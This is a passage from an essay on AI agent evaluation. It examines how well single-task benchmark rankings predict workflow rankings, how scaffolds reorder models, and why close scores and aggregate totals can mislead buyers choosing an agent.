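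Several models break the pattern, though. Qwen3-235B ranks eight places lower on workflows than on single actions, and Gemini-3-Pro, Mimo-V2-Flash and Devstral-2512 each fall six places. DeepSeek-V3.2 rises seven places, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5.1-Mini each rise six. Gemini-3-Pro's fall reflects only a small difference in score, because the models ranked second to seventh on workflows are within 207 points of each other. Qwen3-235B's fall reflects a much larger one, since it scored four points more than Kimi-K2-Thinking on single actions but 1,517 points fewer on workflows.

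Luck in individual runs can't explain most of the mismatch, because rankings by total score had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of the five rounds. However, the correlation between single-task and workflow results drops to 0.58 without four models that scored almost nothing on the workflows. Yang and colleagues trace most of these models' failures to formatting errors, such as leaving out a line that loads a required library.

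The two tests also gave models different amounts of help. A model had one attempt and no feedback on single actions, but on workflows it made a plan, saw the result of every transaction and could look up balances or try again. That helps explain why the strongest models did better on workflows than on single actions. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 averaged 69 points on single actions. If that were its percentage chance of success on each step, it would complete a three-step workflow 33% of the time, but it passed 41 of the 45 workflows (91%). Some changes in rank may therefore reflect how well a model uses feedback rather than how well it handles tasks that depend on each other.

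Results from other experiments are mixed. In *DeliverBench*, seven agents ranked nearly the same on individual steps as on the final packages (a correlation of 0.89), though both scores come from the same projects. In *SWE-Milestone*, the programming model GPT 5.2-Codex did worse than the general-purpose GPT 5.2 on tasks done in sequence. In *AutoBuddy-Bench*, the model that was best at finding tasks often stopped before doing them.

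In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues ranked nine models by steps passed and by whole projects completed, and the two rankings matched apart from one tie. This is limited evidence that single-task rankings carry over to workflows, because the two measures are bound to be related. The agents built every step on their own earlier code, and a project counts as complete only if all its steps pass. Two of the models also swapped order between types of project. On projects that make code run faster, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.8% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34.7%. On projects that carry a program through successive versions of a standard, Fable 5.1 completed 1.3% and Opus 5.5 completed 8.8%. Zeng and colleagues plan to test the steps in isolation, starting from correct code, which would allow a proper comparison between single-task and workflow results.

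### Few systems and close scores

Most experiments on linked tasks include too few systems to establish how well one ranking predicts another. With seven systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven systems, 121 (2.4%) match a given ranking at least that closely, and another 121 match its reverse, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, 4.8% of the time. The correlation of 0.89 in *DeliverBench* is above the threshold, but a correlation of 0.6 would not be, even though it would be useful to a buyer if it were real.

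The correlation needed to make chance an unlikely explanation falls only slowly as more systems are tested. With ten systems it is about 0.65, so the correlation of 0.49 among the ten best models in *EVM-QuestBench* could be due to chance. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares 11 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with how well they choose between two ways of continuing a long task. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the relationship could be anywhere from almost nonexistent to very strong.

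Single-task scores also predict workflow rankings less reliably when the models have similar scores. A model that is far better overall will probably rank higher on workflows even if they don't suit it, but a particular strength or luck can decide the order of two models that are nearly level.

The top scores on a leaderboard may be too close to rank agents reliably, even on single tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public results for SWE-bench Verified. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 can separate them. The paper then compared each of the top thirty entries with the next one down, counting only the tasks that one solved and the other didn't, since the rest don't show which is better. There were typically 61 such tasks, and one entry would have to solve about 39 of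 them, 17 more than the other, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of agents, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs did.

A mismatch between single-task and workflow rankings is also hard to interpret because single-task benchmarks disagree with each other. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks that both test making code faster. Their rankings of eight shared entries disagree on 9 of 28 pairs, or 32%. On one of these benchmarks, just limiting how much one bad task could lower the total score reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs. By comparison, the single-action and workflow rankings in *EVM-QuestBench* disagree on 23% of pairs.

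### The scaffold is part of what is ranked

A model's rank also depends on the scaffold it runs in. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in each of seven scaffolds (or "harnesses") on 274 office, data and programming tasks. Each task started in a fresh workspace, so these are single-task scores, although many tasks require several related files.

Kimi-K3 came ninth of the ten models in Claude Code, with 60.0 points out of 100, and third in OpenCode, with 69.5. GPT-5.6 Luna came second in Claude Code and seventh in OpenCode. The rank correlation between the two scaffolds is 0.58, and 12 of the 45 pairs of models are ranked in the opposite order. Changing the scaffold on the same tasks reordered these models about as much as moving from single actions to workflows reordered the models in *EVM-QuestBench*. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less affected and came first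 in six of the seven scaffolds.

Each combination of model, scaffold and task ran only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. To test whether matching the scaffold to the model helps, Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested the choice on others. Average scores were almost the same as with one scaffold for all the models, which suggests that many of the small differences don't carry over to new tasks. However, matching raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 percentage points.

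Ranking models by the share of tasks they complete in full can give a different order from ranking them by average score. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 71.6 points and completed 63 tasks in full, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B averaged 61.7 points and completed 79.

The SWE-bench leaderboard shows larger differences between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. The scaffold Agentless does better than a rival with one model and worse with another. But different teams submitted these entries at different times and with different amounts of effort, so the scaffolds may not be the cause of these differences. *Harness-Bench* is better evidence because it tested every combination of model and scaffold under the same conditions.

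A scaffold that makes little difference on a few tasks may still matter on a long job. CORPGEN's planning and memory made no difference to agents given 12 tasks but raised the completion rate of agents given 46. A single-task ranking made in one scaffold can therefore mislead a company, both because the company uses a different scaffold and because its work is longer.

### When one total hides the failure

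One drawback of scoring whole workflows is that the score doesn't show what went wrong. *FlowBench* (Kurjan and Cribbs, 2026) makes this criticism of benchmarks in bioinformatics, where agents plan and run analyses of biological data. It tested 23 models separately on planning an analysis, dealing with faults and interpreting results.

In Cribbs's *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, most models scored at or near 100% on ordinary planning requests that named the software to use. When the request gave only the biological question and the data, every model scored between 44% and 57%, and expensive models did no better than cheap ones. Averaging the two scores would hide this gap and make all the models look fairly good at planning.

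Some of the test data were damaged beyond repair, for example because a file was cut short, and the right response was to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in 75% of these cases and never proposed an unsafe repair. OpenAI's o3 proposed an unsafe repair in half of the cases, which let the analysis run to the end on bad data. A benchmark that only checked whether the analysis finished would count those runs as successes.

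Kurjan and Cribbs work for Entelo Bio, which makes the FlowAgent scaffold used in these tests, so they have an interest in this way of measuring agents. The criticism doesn't depend on their figures, though, because *EVM-QuestBench* shows the same problem. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1-Mini have almost the same total there (5,724 and 5,700 points), but Qwen3-235B is much better at single actions and GPT-5.1-Mini at workflows. A company that needs one of these abilities could pick the model that is worse at it if it looked only at the total.

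Separate scores for each ability can't replace the workflow score either. Devstral-2512 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored similarly on single actions (2,892 and 3,071 points), but on workflows Devstral scored 21 and DeepSeek scored 3,638.

Evaluations should report scores for the whole workflow and for each of its tasks, with each task scored both alone and inside the workflow. Comparing a task's two scores shows whether an agent lacks a skill or does worse because the tasks are linked. A buyer can then use the inexpensive single-task scores to rule out weak models and run the few that remain on whole workflows, in the scaffold that the company will use. That test needs enough workflows to distinguish a real difference from chance. If two agents get different results on 20 of 100 workflows, one of them has to win at least 15 of those 20 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
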